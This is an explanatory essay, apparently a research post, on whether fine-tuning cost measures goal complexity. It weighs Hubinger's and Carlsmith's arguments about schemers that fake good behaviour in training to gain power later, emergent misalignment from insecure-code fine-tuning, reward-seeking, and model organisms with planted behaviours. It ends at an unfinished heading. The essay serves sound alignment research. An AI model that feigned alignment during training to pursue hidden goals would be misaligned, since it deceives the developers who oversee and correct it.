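# Fine-tuning cost as a measure of the complexity of a model's goal

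## Goals, capabilities and fine-tuning

A large language model is a neural network that learns to produce text by predicting it, which takes an enormous amount of text. The 7-billion-parameter model in Olmo 3, a family of open models led by the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the first stage of its training alone, as Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues note in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). Changing how a trained model tends to behave can take far less text. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned a raw 65-billion-parameter model into a serviceable assistant with 1,000 examples, or about 750,000 tokens. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks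 answered with insecure code, and the share of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions rose from 0% to 20%.

Fine-tuning can take less than one million tokens, several million times fewer than the trillions used in pretraining. It is unclear whether fine-tuning cost is a good measure of how complex the new behaviour is, or the goal behind it. The argument for this is that a goal can't be very complex if a thousand examples are enough to install it. Some arguments about which goals AI systems will acquire depend on how complex those goals are, and nobody has a good way of measuring that, so a proxy that is easy to measure in the laboratory would be useful.

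### Pre-training, post-training and adapters

A network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Most of them are entries in large matrices, and they stay fixed once training stops. The network's activations are the numbers it computes from those parameters while it processes a text, so they differ from text to text.

In pre-training, developers show the network text from books, web pages and code, and adjust its parameters to make the token that came next in the text more probable. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) gives the usual amount as hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The resulting model continues text but does not yet follow instructions (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026), and it may well continue a question with more questions.

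Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token method but applies it to a much smaller set of curated dialogues in which an assistant answers well. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback when the scorer is a second network trained on human comparisons of answers. Post-training is still sizeable in absolute terms. Olmo 3's took 45 billion tokens, and for the 32-billion-parameter version, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about nine days of post-training after about 47 days of base training. The very small numbers come from separate experiments, in which researchers take a finished or half-finished model and train it a little further. Fine-tuning is the general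 word for any such further training, usually on little data.

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every parameter in a model. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, introduced a method that trains far fewer. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds to it the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, training only $B$ and $A$. Suppose $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million parameters. Then $B$ has 4,096 rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and 4,096 columns, where $r$ is the adapter's rank. The adapter therefore has $r \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096)$ parameters. At rank 1 that is 8,192, about one two-thousandth of the full matrix. A rank-1 adapter computes a single number from the incoming activations and adds a fixed direction, scaled by that number, to the outgoing ones. Rank 8, the setting in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), allows eight such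 operations and uses 65,536 parameters. Adapters usually attach to several of a model's matrices, but their total size typically stays below 1% of the model's parameters.

At 16 bits per parameter, the rank-1 adapter takes up 16 kilobytes. It is useless by itself because it only describes how to change a matrix that it doesn't contain.

Fine-tuning cost is the amount of some resource needed to change a model's disposition. Researchers can measure parameters, bits, examples, training steps or the size of the change in the weights. A change can be small by one of these measures and large by another, so calling it "cheap" means little unless the reader knows which one was used. For example, ordinary fine-tuning on only a thousand examples can shift every parameter of a 65-billion-parameter model. A very small adapter may still need a lot of training data; Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained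 some of theirs on 395,000 mathematics problems.

### Skill and ends

Two chess programs can be equally skilled but pursue opposite goals, even if they share the same rules, search through possible moves, and network for estimating the chance of winning from any position. One program plays the move with the highest estimate, while the other plays the move with the lowest and so tries to lose. The second program would be a strong opponent in a contest where both sides wanted to lose.

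A capability is what a system can do when someone directs or induces it to do it. A goal is what the system steers towards across varied situations. A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in some way, such as declining harmful requests or answering at length, and it may or may not come from a goal. A game-playing program that loses because it always opens with the same blunder has a disposition to blunder, but losing is not its goal, because it may play to win from a position where the blunder is unavailable.

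Most fine-tuning experiments establish a disposition but leave open whether a goal lies behind it. Zhou and colleagues included 13 training examples in which the assistant partly or fully rejects a harmful request and explains why. The resulting model tended to respond safely, but not consistently. It did so for 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but for only six of the ten with malicious intent. Betley and colleagues go further and describe the diffuse harmful behaviour they produced across domains as "non-goal-directed". If they are right, producing such behaviour with little fine-tuning is evidence about how much fine-tuning a disposition requires, and a further argument is needed to draw conclusions about the complexity of a goal.

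The chess programs also show why a small change is ambiguous even when a goal is clearly involved. They could differ by only a minus sign in the code, but that doesn't make losing at chess a one-character goal, because losing can't be defined without the rules of the game. One character is enough only because the rest of the program, including those rules, is already written.

### The shortest description

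To make "simple" and "complex" precise, computer scientists measure the length of descriptions. Consider two strings of a million digits each, which begin like this:

0101010101010101010101…

0110100011101011001011…

The first string repeats 01 to the end, so the instruction "print 01 half a million times" reproduces it. If the second records a million coin tosses, almost certainly no instruction much shorter than the string itself will reproduce it. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) describes it more informally as the length of the file after the best possible compression. Most strings are like the second, because there are too few short programs to print them all. The counting argument in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) implies that at least 99.9%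 of all million-digit binary strings can't be shortened by more than ten bits.

A goal can be written as a rule for scoring outcomes in some fixed language, and its complexity is the length of the shortest such rule. Its conditional complexity is the length of the shortest rule that can also draw on some other object, whose own length isn't counted. For example, the goal of losing at chess is fairly complex by itself, but has almost no conditional complexity given a program that plays to win.

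No procedure can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds some huge number. This program would be short, because it would contain little more than the procedure and the number, and even a billion takes only 30 bits to write down. If the number were large enough, the program's length would be less than the complexity of the string it prints. That is impossible, because a string's complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

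Complexity can still be bounded from above, because a string's complexity is at most the length of any program that prints it. No general method can determine whether a shorter program exists, and Vitányi stresses that one never knows how close an approximation is to the true value. An ordinary compression tool can't find a pattern in the digits of π, for example, although a short program generates them all. The same asymmetry applies to fine-tuning. If a 16-kilobyte adapter produces some disposition, then, given the model, the change needs at most 16 kilobytes plus the code to run the adapter. Failure to find a smaller adapter is only weak evidence that none exists.

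Measured complexity also depends on the choice of programming language. Translating between two languages takes a fixed number of bits, whatever the string, which is negligible for long strings but can outweigh everything else for short ones. Vitányi raises this kind of objection to published estimates for very short strings, where the values are below 20 bits and the neglected constant is, by his estimate, well over 100. If two goals differ by a few dozen bits, which one counts as simpler may depend on the language.

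### Why the complexity of goals matters

Good behaviour in training does not settle what a model's goal is, since a model might perform well because it wants to help or because good performance serves some other goal. If training favours simple solutions, then among the goals that fit the training equally well, a model is more likely to end up with a simple one, so the relative complexity of goals is evidence about which goal it will have. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers an argument of this form for the worry that models will perform well in order to gain power later, and gives it little independent weight. The premise about training has some support. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers randomly drew the parameters of small networks that compute true-or-false functions, and functions with short descriptions turned up far more often than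 functions with long ones. The same paper doubts that this reflects any universal preference for simplicity, but *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping weights small, a standard practice, already strongly favours algorithmic simplicity. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that nobody has proved the link between an individual network's simplicity and its success on new data. These results all concern whole functions or whole networks, whereas a goal is only one part of what a network computes, so a preference for simple networks need not imply a preference for simple goals.

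### Three readings of a cheap change

Suppose a thousand examples, or an adapter of a few kilobytes, changes what a model does. One explanation is that the new goal is simple, meaning that its description is short even for a reader who has never seen the model. If so, fine-tuning cost is a rough measure of goal complexity and bears directly on what training would favour. The same change should then take little fine-tuning in many different models, including models that know little about the subject.

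The goal may instead have been represented in the model already. Its full description might be very long, but the model learned nearly all of it in pre-training, and fine-tuning adds only the information needed to pick out an existing concept and make it the model's goal. A model trained on a large part of the internet, for example, has learned a good deal about both honesty and cruelty. Zhou and colleagues proposed a precursor of this view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge and capabilities from pre-training and that later training teaches it which style and format to use. In support, they found that their model could hold a coherent conversation over several turns although none of its 1,000 fine-tuning examples was a dialogue, and that adding 30 dialogues improved it markedly. But their hypothesis is about knowledge, capabilities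 and format, and extending it to goals requires a further argument. A small training set also doesn't prove by itself that the model already had what fine-tuning seems to teach it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) distinguishes surfacing a latent capability from teaching a new one, and looks for a way to tell which has happened. If the goal was already represented, a small amount of fine-tuning should be enough only in models that have learned the relevant concepts.

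A low fine-tuning cost may also mean that the old disposition was shallow, so that a small disturbance would undo it whatever the content. The cost then reflects how weak the old disposition was and reveals almost nothing about what replaced it. A harmless example comes from *Assert, don't describe* (2026), an experiment on how language models reason about animal welfare. Fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter Llama model on just 100 passages tended to erode its favourable stance, even across passages with quite different styles. Style still mattered, as hedged passages lowered the score to 0.663 while assertive ones left it at 0.805, slightly above where it began. The erosion was weaker in a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, though that model started from a lower score and so had less room to fall.

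If the shallowness of the old disposition is the whole explanation, unrelated training of the same size should do about as much damage. As a control, Betley and colleagues trained other models in nearly the same way on secure code, and those models did not show similar misbehaviour. The content of the examples therefore mattered in that experiment, and shallowness cannot fully explain the result.

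## How complex a goal is once the model knows the world

To compare the complexity of goals in trained networks, researchers need some way of separating a network's goal from everything else in it. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed one in a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), which he published under the name evhub. He treats a model as three components: a world model, an optimization procedure that looks for ways to reach a goal, and the goal itself. The complexity of the whole is then roughly a sum:

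$$K(\text{model}) \approx K(\text{world model}) + K(\text{optimization procedure}) + K(\text{goal})$$

In the chess programs, the rules and the network that rates positions would be the world model, the search through moves would be the optimization procedure, and the instruction to pick the highest or lowest rating would be the goal. Hubinger doesn't expect trained networks to divide this neatly, but he thinks conclusions from the simple picture will still apply to them.

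### Why a schemer can have a simple goal

Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training specifically to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. Suppose developers train a model to follow instructions helpfully and honestly, but its goal is to maximise the number of stamps that exist in the long run. If the model has learned that it is in training, and that developers will change its goal if it behaves badly, following instructions now is a good way to get more stamps later. The same reasoning works for paperclips or gold coins. A model whose only goal is a high score on its current task might also fake good behaviour, but it isn't a schemer in this sense because it isn't trying to gain power later.

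Hubinger assumes that training is demanding enough that every surviving candidate model behaves perfectly in it. All candidates then need about the same world model and optimization procedure, so they differ in complexity mainly because of their goals. The first candidate's goal is the training objective itself, all of which it must encode. The second has a goal such as doing whatever a certain person wants, which is shorter but must still pick out the right person in every situation. The third, a schemer, needs only some long-term goal, and the simplest one will do. A more complex training objective therefore makes the first two candidates more complex, but not the schemer. If training favours simple models, it will favour the schemer once the objective is complex enough.

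This argument applies only if the outcome of training depends on the properties of the finished model, not on the route training took. Hubinger has a separate argument for when the route matters, based on the order in which a model learns things. The first argument also requires a complex training objective. Hubinger guesses, without much confidence, that pre-training alone won't produce schemers, mainly because predicting text is a simple objective.

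### Code length and parameter count

Hubinger measures complexity by the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm that a network's weights carry out. Carlsmith calls this re-writing simplicity. It means replacing a messy network with a program that does the same thing, in a language such as Python, and counting the program's length. As with any description length, the result depends on the language, and Carlsmith finds it unclear whether that matters here. It is also unclear what counts as a rewriting. A program that lists all the parameters and performs the network's multiplications would be accurate, but it would be as long as the network and no line in it would state the goal. The measure assumes that the network carries out a more abstract algorithm with a shorter description.

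Parameter simplicity measures how simple an algorithm is by how many parameters the network uses to implement it, so the algorithm doesn't have to be described in a second language. An algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them free for other things that improve performance. Carlsmith finds this the most compelling reason to think that training favours simplicity at all. But he leaves open how to count the parameters. One parameter can contribute to many computations, so there may be no clear answer to whether it belongs to the goal.

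One explanation why training might favour simple functions is that patterns in the world tend to be simple, so a learner that favours simple patterns predicts better. Carlsmith points out that this explanation applies less readily to goals. Except on some views in ethics, there is no true goal that a model would be more likely to find by trying simple ones first.

### Paying for a concept only once

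How much could a schemer save by having a simple goal? Carlsmith begins with the cost of representing a concept such as honesty from scratch. He takes GPT-4 to have on the order of a trillion parameters. Suppose that at most 1% of them, or ten billion, go to representing concepts as complex as honesty, and that the model has at least 10,000 such concepts. Then honesty takes at most

$$\frac{0.01 \times 10^{12}}{10^{4}} = 10^{6}$$

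parameters. Even if the simplest scheming goal took only one parameter, the schemer would save at most 999,999, or about a millionth of the network.

Neither the 1% nor the 10,000 comes from a measurement. Carlsmith considers the result quite conservative and mentions that a large dictionary has about 500,000 words. With that many concepts, the bound would fall to 20,000 parameters. The division also treats each concept as having its own parameters. If concepts share parameters, honesty might involve far more than a million, although most of those would be there anyway for other concepts.

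A bigger problem is that the schemer has to pay for the concept too. It can't pretend to be honest without knowing what its developers mean by honesty, so the concept belongs in the world model whatever the goal is. Counting it again as part of the goal would charge for it twice. Carlsmith credits this point to Hubinger and his co-authors, whose *Conditioning Predictive Models* appeared in 2023. With $W$ for the world model, $O$ for the optimization procedure and $g$ for the goal, the sum becomes

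$$K(W, O, g) \approx K(W) + K(O \mid W) + K(g \mid W, O),$$

where the bar means "given". The last term is the goal's conditional complexity. If the model already represents honesty, it covers only what Hubinger calls a pointer, which selects that concept as the target of the optimization procedure. Carlsmith's illustration compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese aesthetic of imperfect and impermanent things. Wabi-sabi may well take more parameters to represent, but he doubts that a model with both concepts would need meaningfully more parameters to pursue it.

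Robert Kirk raised a similar objection in a comment under Hubinger's talk. A schemer must be able to refer to the training objective to plan around it, and an honest model could use the same reference as its goal. The honest goal should then be about as complex as the scheming one. Hubinger answered that a schemer needn't store what its developers want in its weights, because it can work this out from its general knowledge whenever it runs. That is plausible if the world model is extremely compact, say a set of physical laws from which the model derives everything else, and Kirk eventually accepted the answer for that case. But such a compact world model is a poor description of a language model, which has probably stored the concept of honesty during pre-training, so its goal could refer to that concept.

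### The fifty-bit estimate

Carlsmith's second estimate covers only the pointer. Suppose a model has $2^{50}$ concepts, about $10^{15}$, and any of them could become its goal. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept its own label, so with reasonably efficient labels a pointer takes at most 50 bits on average. Suppose also that the honest goal needs a pointer of average length, that each bit takes up one parameter, and that the schemer's pointer takes up none. The schemer then saves at most 50 parameters, one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network.

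A model with $2^{50}$ concepts would have a thousand concepts for every parameter, which is hard to believe if it stores them separately, but the estimate barely depends on this number. A label takes 19 bits if there are 500,000 concepts and 14 bits if there are 10,000. The other assumptions matter more. The estimate assumes efficient labels, and there is no obvious reason why training would produce them. It also leaves out the machinery needed to make the labelled concept guide behaviour, which is harmless only if every goal needs the same machinery. Finally, it treats the goal as a single concept. Following instructions in a helpful, harmless and honest way involves at least four, plus a rule for when they conflict. Four labels at 50 bits each take 200 bits, and the rule could add many more.

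Whether a 50-bit advantage is small depends on how training favours simplicity. As a share of the network's capacity, it is negligible. But Hubinger assumes that each additional bit of complexity halves a model's probability, so a 50-bit advantage makes the schemer $2^{50}$ (about a million billion) times more likely. In the discussion under his talk, he treats factors of two and four as very small because they correspond to only one or two bits, and he would be surprised if the difference between schemers and other models were that small in either direction. Carlsmith declines to assume that training selects models in this way, so the two could agree on the number of bits and still disagree about what it implies.

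### Whether goals work like pointers

If every label has the same length, no goal has a simpler pointer than any other. Carlsmith gets a difference by imagining a database in which concepts that take fewer parameters to store also have shorter addresses. Pleasure might take 23 parameters and be entry 15, while wabi-sabi takes 10,000 parameters and is entry 125,355. In binary these addresses take 4 and 17 bits, so a difference of nearly 10,000 parameters in storage shrinks to 13 bits in the pointer. No known feature of neural networks produces such an ordering. The shortest addresses could just as well go to the most used concepts, and in a model trained to be helpful and honest those might include helpfulness and honesty. Carlsmith likewise notes that if prominence in training makes a concept easier to pursue, this benefits the intended goal too.

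In what Carlsmith thinks is probably the best version of the argument, some concepts are easier to turn into goals than others, for reasons that need not involve how much storage they take. A schemer can have any of a great many goals, so training can produce whichever is easiest. If the honest goal is entry 12,634 in a list of possible goals and some scheming goal is among the first 100, specifying the scheming goal takes about seven fewer bits. A strange consequence is that if maximizing hydrogen happened to be the simplest long-term goal, training a model to collect gold coins should give it that goal, even if hydrogen never came up in training. Carlsmith is sceptical, partly because he doubts that the route training takes can be ignored.

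The picture also depends on a network keeping its goal in one place. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that networks probably won't do this, because a network with a replaceable goal has to retain knowledge useful only for other goals and can't specialize in the task at hand. On their view, a network learns many habits that different contexts activate, and a goal is people's convenient summary of the resulting behaviour. A commenter objected that evolution also shaped whole organisms at once and still produced very modular ones.

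Language models may be a special case, because predicting text by people who plan ahead requires some machinery for planning, even if the model doesn't use it to pursue anything itself. Hubinger and his co-authors suggest in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that further training might repurpose this machinery fairly easily. They also consider the possibility that a fine-tuned model still predicts text, and that fine-tuning only selects the kind of text, such as the answers of a very helpful assistant. A prompt supplies the description of that assistant from outside the model, but a fine-tuned model has to store it in its weights, and a sufficiently detailed description could be more complex than a schemer with a simple goal. The fine-tuning cost would then include the complexity of describing a character, which could far exceed that of a pointer to one concept.

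If there is no slot, a goal may not have a single fine-tuning cost. Making a model honest about medicine, the law and itself might take three separate changes. Even a system with an explicit objective may not steer towards it. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes operation plans and a classifier estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The system picks the plan with the lowest score. They expect that, given enough plans to choose from, it would find ones that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as cleaning the operating theatre constantly and never operating. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital's administrator into cancelling all surgery. Locating this system's objective and measuring its length would be easy, but wouldn't reveal how the system behaves.

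Another disputable assumption in Hubinger's sum is that schemers and honest models have the same optimization procedure. A schemer has to work out that performing well now serves its goal, and it has to watch for opportunities to stop cooperating. Carlsmith thinks this reasoning could require additional parameters. He guesses that its disadvantages, including the extra computing time, substantially outweigh the advantage of a simpler goal. Hubinger agrees that a schemer needs more computation but argues that it doesn't need a longer description, because the same general planning ability serves any goal.

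Kirk questions whether it is easy to make a goal long-term. The model must have a conception of the long term and be able to plan that far ahead, and some of the goals it picks up in training may make sense only within a single task. There is little evidence either way. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that there were some examples of models learning unintended goals, but that its authors had not yet seen long-term goals arise this way.

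### Counting functions or counting programs

Belrose and Pope's main target is the counting argument, which concludes that training will probably produce a schemer because many more goals lead to scheming than to honest good performance. They respond with a parallel argument about addition. In an experiment they cite, researchers trained a network on 992 problems that each added two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the training data is

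$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000 - 992},$$

which has about 430 million digits. Nearly all of these functions fail on new problems, yet trained networks do learn to add. Counting functions gives the wrong prediction here, and Belrose and Pope conclude that counting goals is no more reliable.

Hubinger replied in a comment under the essay that one should count programs, including all the different ways of writing each of them. Imagine a computer that reads random bits from an endless tape until it has a complete program. A particular program of $n$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-n}$. Now suppose that a program for addition takes 100 bits, while one that memorizes the training problems takes 200 bits, plus another $m$ bits to fix its answers to all other problems. There are $2^m$ ways of filling in those last bits, so the total probability of memorizing is

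$$2^m \times 2^{-(200+m)} = 2^{-200}.$$

The huge number of memorizing functions cancels out, and addition is $2^{100}$ times more likely than memorizing. This way of counting correctly predicts that networks will generalize.

Hubinger then applies this reasoning to goals. Suppose an honest goal takes $a$ bits, while a scheming goal takes $l$ bits to make it long-term and $b$ bits for its content, such as stamps or gold coins. For the sake of argument, he grants that the honest goal is simpler than any particular scheming goal, so $a < l + b$, but he assumes that $l < a$. Since any content will do, the $b$ bits cancel out just as the $m$ bits did. The total probability of scheming is then proportional to $2^{-l}$, and that of the honest goal to $2^{-a}$. If $a$ is 40, $l$ is 10 and $b$ is 45, the honest goal is about 33,000 times more likely than any one scheming goal, but scheming as a whole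 is about a billion times more likely than the honest goal.

The argument now depends on the assumption that $l$ is smaller than $a$, which Hubinger acknowledges could be disputed. Using conditional complexity makes this assumption less secure. If the model already has the concept of honesty, $a$ may be only a few dozen bits, while $l$ still has to cover whatever it takes to make a model pursue anything over the long term.

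One of the essay's authors answered that giving short programs exponentially more weight is a substantive assumption about what is likely, and saw no reason to expect it to hold for neural networks. The essay similarly objects that if "simple" means having a short description in an efficient code, and an efficient code gives short descriptions to likely things, then calling a goal simple only repeats that it is likely. Carlsmith calls this "trivial simplicity" and sets it aside for the same reason. Hubinger said he would be happy to count the parameter settings of real networks instead, but didn't think researchers understood them well enough to do it.

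Belrose has since worked on that problem. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the chance that randomly drawn parameters would land in the region around a trained network where behaviour stays almost the same. A smaller chance means a more complex network. For a language model with 31 million parameters, they estimate a chance of about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$, which corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits. They also found that networks that generalized badly occupied smaller regions than those that generalized well. This fits Hubinger's view that simplicity explains why networks generalize, without relying on imaginary programs on a tape.

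However, the method assigns a number to the whole network rather than to its goal. Isolating the goal's contribution by subtracting the estimates for two models that differ only in their goals would be hard, because 50 bits is about one part in 24 million of the total for even this small model, and the underlying method often gives only a lower bound on the size of the region.

### What a measured pointer cost would settle

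Fine-tuning cost is one candidate for measuring how many bits it takes to turn a concept that a model already has into its goal. With such a measure, researchers could compare honesty with stamp collecting in the same model. If both took the same number of bits, then the complexity of honesty as a concept would not make it a more complex goal, at least in that model. If honesty took thousands of bits more, Carlsmith's 50-bit estimate would be wrong, and the simplicity argument would be harder to dismiss.

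Hubinger's counting argument could still hold if the costs turned out equal. It depends on $l$, the cost of having some long-term goal or other, whereas an experiment that gives a model the goal of collecting stamps measures $l + b$. Researchers might get closer to $l$ by giving copies of one model many different long-term goals and looking for what the changes have in common. The measurement also wouldn't show how much a difference in cost affects which goal training produces. A difference of 13 bits would make one goal about 8,000 times more likely than another if each bit halves the probability, but would make almost no difference if all that matters is how much of the network's capacity those bits take up. To find out, researchers would have to train many models from scratch on data that fits two goals equally well and see how often each goal emerged.

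Belrose and Pope could accept any of these measurements and still deny that they measure a goal. On their view, fine-tuning changes patterns of behaviour. Whether it makes sense to call the new pattern honesty, or stamp collecting, would depend on what the model does in situations unlike those in the fine-tuning data.

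## From the cost of a change to the complexity of a goal

Suppose researchers fine-tune a model until it tries to collect stamps, and the change fits into a few kilobytes. They might conclude that stamp collecting is a simple goal, and that training would tend to favour it. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The fine-tuning changed the model's goal and left its capabilities alone.
2. The change they found is close to the smallest that works.
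3. The size of the smallest change equals the complexity of the new goal, given the model.
4. That complexity is the one that simplicity arguments are about.

If the fine-tuning changed only the model's manner, the few kilobytes measure something other than a goal. If 50 bits would have produced the same change, the few kilobytes overstate the goal's complexity by a factor of several hundred. And if the model already knew all about stamps, the count leaves out nearly all of the goal's content. These errors are easier to see in a toy model whose fine-tuning costs are known exactly.

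### A toy model with a goal slot

The toy model has a table of $2^{20}$ concepts, a little over a million. The table's definition of stamps is 100 bits long, and its definition of honesty is 10,000 bits long. The model also has a goal slot that holds a 20-bit number, and the model's planning machinery pursues the concept with that number in the table. A single extra bit connects the slot to the planning machinery.

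Someone who wants to change this model's goal can do three things. Removal sets the connecting bit to zero, so that the model no longer pursues anything, and costs one bit. Replacement overwrites the number in the slot with that of another listed concept, and costs 20 bits. Installation gives the model a goal that its table doesn't contain, so the full definition has to come from outside. If that definition is 3,000 bits long, installation costs 3,000 bits. (Specifying which kind of change to make would take another bit or two, which the toy model ignores.)

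Replacement takes 20 bits for both stamps and honesty, although the definition of honesty is a hundred times longer. A very complex goal can therefore have a low fine-tuning cost. Measuring the complexity of honesty would require a second model whose table lacks both concepts. In that model, stamps would take 100 bits and honesty 10,000.

The equal costs don't depend much on the numbering scheme. There are only $2^{19}-1$ strings of fewer than 19 bits, so under any scheme more than half of the concepts in the table will have labels of at least 19 bits. A different scheme could give only a few concepts very short labels.

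The cost also depends on the new goal and hardly at all on the old one. Switching to honesty takes 20 bits whether the model was pursuing stamps or something with a 10,000-bit definition. The exception is a new goal whose number is close to the old goal's. If the two numbers differ in a single digit, specifying which of the 20 digits to flip takes five bits. Only 20 of the million concepts are that close to any given goal. For a program that plays chess to win, losing is a close goal of this kind.

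Removing the goal takes a one-bit change, whatever the goal was. A researcher who sees the bit flip and the behaviour stop learns that the goal could be disconnected, but not whether it was stamps, honesty or an installed goal of 3,000 bits. The ease of removing a disposition, such as refusing harmful requests, is therefore poor evidence about how complex that disposition is.

Finally, a change can take far more bits than its reversal. Going from stamps to the unlisted goal takes 3,000 bits, and going back takes 20, because the table already held a definition of stamp collecting but not of the unlisted goal. The difference would be the same if the model had started with honesty, so it doesn't show that the model naturally tends towards stamp collecting or that stamp collecting is a very simple goal.

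### Telling a new goal from a new manner

A model that mentions stamps in every reply may have learned only a habit of speech. In the toy model, this habit would be a change outside the goal slot, so we could learn nothing about the slot from its cost. A test for a goal has to include situations where the goal and the habit lead to different actions.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces the problem with a well-known example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. As long as the coin stays there, an agent that wants the coin behaves the same as one that just runs to the right, but we can tell them apart by moving the coin.

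For the stamp collector, the equivalent would be a situation that the fine-tuning data didn't cover and in which talking about stamps isn't enough to get any. For example, the usual dealer might have closed, or the model might need money first. If the model looks for another dealer or tries to earn the money, these intermediate steps are good evidence of a goal, especially if no training example demonstrated them.

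*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes a test of this type. A language model in a grid has to fetch a key to unlock a door that blocks the way to its goal. It reached the goal about 99% of the time. In other variants, an object that looked useful but carried no reward also systematically influenced the model's behaviour. The paper conjectures that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that the instructions in the prompt don't fully suppress this association. The goal came from a prompt, so the experiment doesn't measure a fine-tuning cost, but it shows that a model can pursue a goal competently while old habits still affect its behaviour. A fine-tuned model could easily combine a new goal with old habits in the same way.

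Another option is to change what the model believes. Suppose a model gives long answers, either because it seeks reward and thinks graders like them, or out of habit. If it comes to believe that graders prefer short answers, a reward-seeker should start giving short ones, while a model acting out of habit should carry on as before. Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking by instilling contrasting beliefs. This tests the goal more directly than counting how often a behaviour occurs, because it checks whether the behaviour depends on what the model expects it to achieve.

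A model fine-tuned toward a new goal should also keep its old skills. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) studies model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given some unusual behaviour. It compares two that show the same planted quirk about 71% of the time. One answers ordinary questions normally, while the other degenerates into repeating itself. The two fine-tunes would look equivalent if judged only by how often the quirk appears.

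Wang and colleagues also re-examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden rules for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. The models' chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's, and they scored 46.7% on a scale where 100% means a judge can't tell a model's reasoning from the original's. Much of this damage disappeared when Wang and colleagues retrained the same rules using pairs of better and worse answers, so the original fine-tunes had changed the models more than the rules required. A measure of the size of those fine-tunes would therefore include the damage, or whatever shortcut caused it, as well as the rule.

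They recommend testing each model organism for general knowledge, chat quality and the naturalness of its reasoning and activations, as well as the planted behaviour. They also test whether the behaviour disappears when its trigger is removed. A model that shows the behaviour everywhere may have learned a simpler rule than the intended one, in which case the measured cost would be the cost of that simpler rule.

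### Retargeting a maze-solver

The toy model has a clear counterpart in earlier research. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network of 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When it could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner instead.

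A layer about halfway through the network has 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of these channels track where the cheese is. When they set a single activation in one of the 11 to a high value, without any retraining, the network often went to the corresponding place in the maze, regardless of where the real cheese was.

This change takes only 31 bits to specify, with 15 to pick out one of the 32,768 ($2^{15}$) activations and 16 for its new value. The grid has 256 positions, so if the channel and value stay the same, choosing a different destination takes only eight bits, which looks a lot like writing a number into a goal slot.

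But the edit only partly worked. In 13-by-13 mazes, Mini and colleagues calculated the network's average probability of taking each step on the direct path to a chosen square. It was 0.647 after editing one activation and 0.695 after editing all 11 channels. Putting the cheese on the square worked better than either edit, which suggests that parts of the network they hadn't identified also track the cheese. Squares far from the path to the top-right corner were harder to target. The 31 bits therefore specify only a partial change, and a complete one may take many more.

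The network also had no single goal to overwrite. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. Being close to the cheese made the network more likely to go for it. A slot with one number can't represent this, because the network needs both goals and a way to decide between them.

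The edit also may not have changed a goal at all. Someone who wants cheese and hears that it is in the kitchen will go there, but still wants the same thing. When Mini and colleagues copied the 11 channels from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the network's preferred move at the decision point changed in 40% of cases, compared with only 11% when they copied them from a different maze with the cheese in the same place. The channels thus mainly carry information about where the cheese is. Mini and colleagues interpret them as representations of the network's goal, but editing them could equally give the network false information about the maze, which would change its world model.

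Their experiments with removal and strengthening gave asymmetric results. They recorded how the network's activations differ when cheese is present and when it is absent, and called this difference the cheese vector. Subtracting it made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, often much as if it could no longer see the cheese. Adding it had no effect, which may be for the same reason that setting the connecting bit to one in the toy model does nothing if it is already one. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner did draw the network towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the network away. Even in a network this small, the cost of weakening a goal can't be inferred from the cost of strengthening it.

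### Language models with planted objectives

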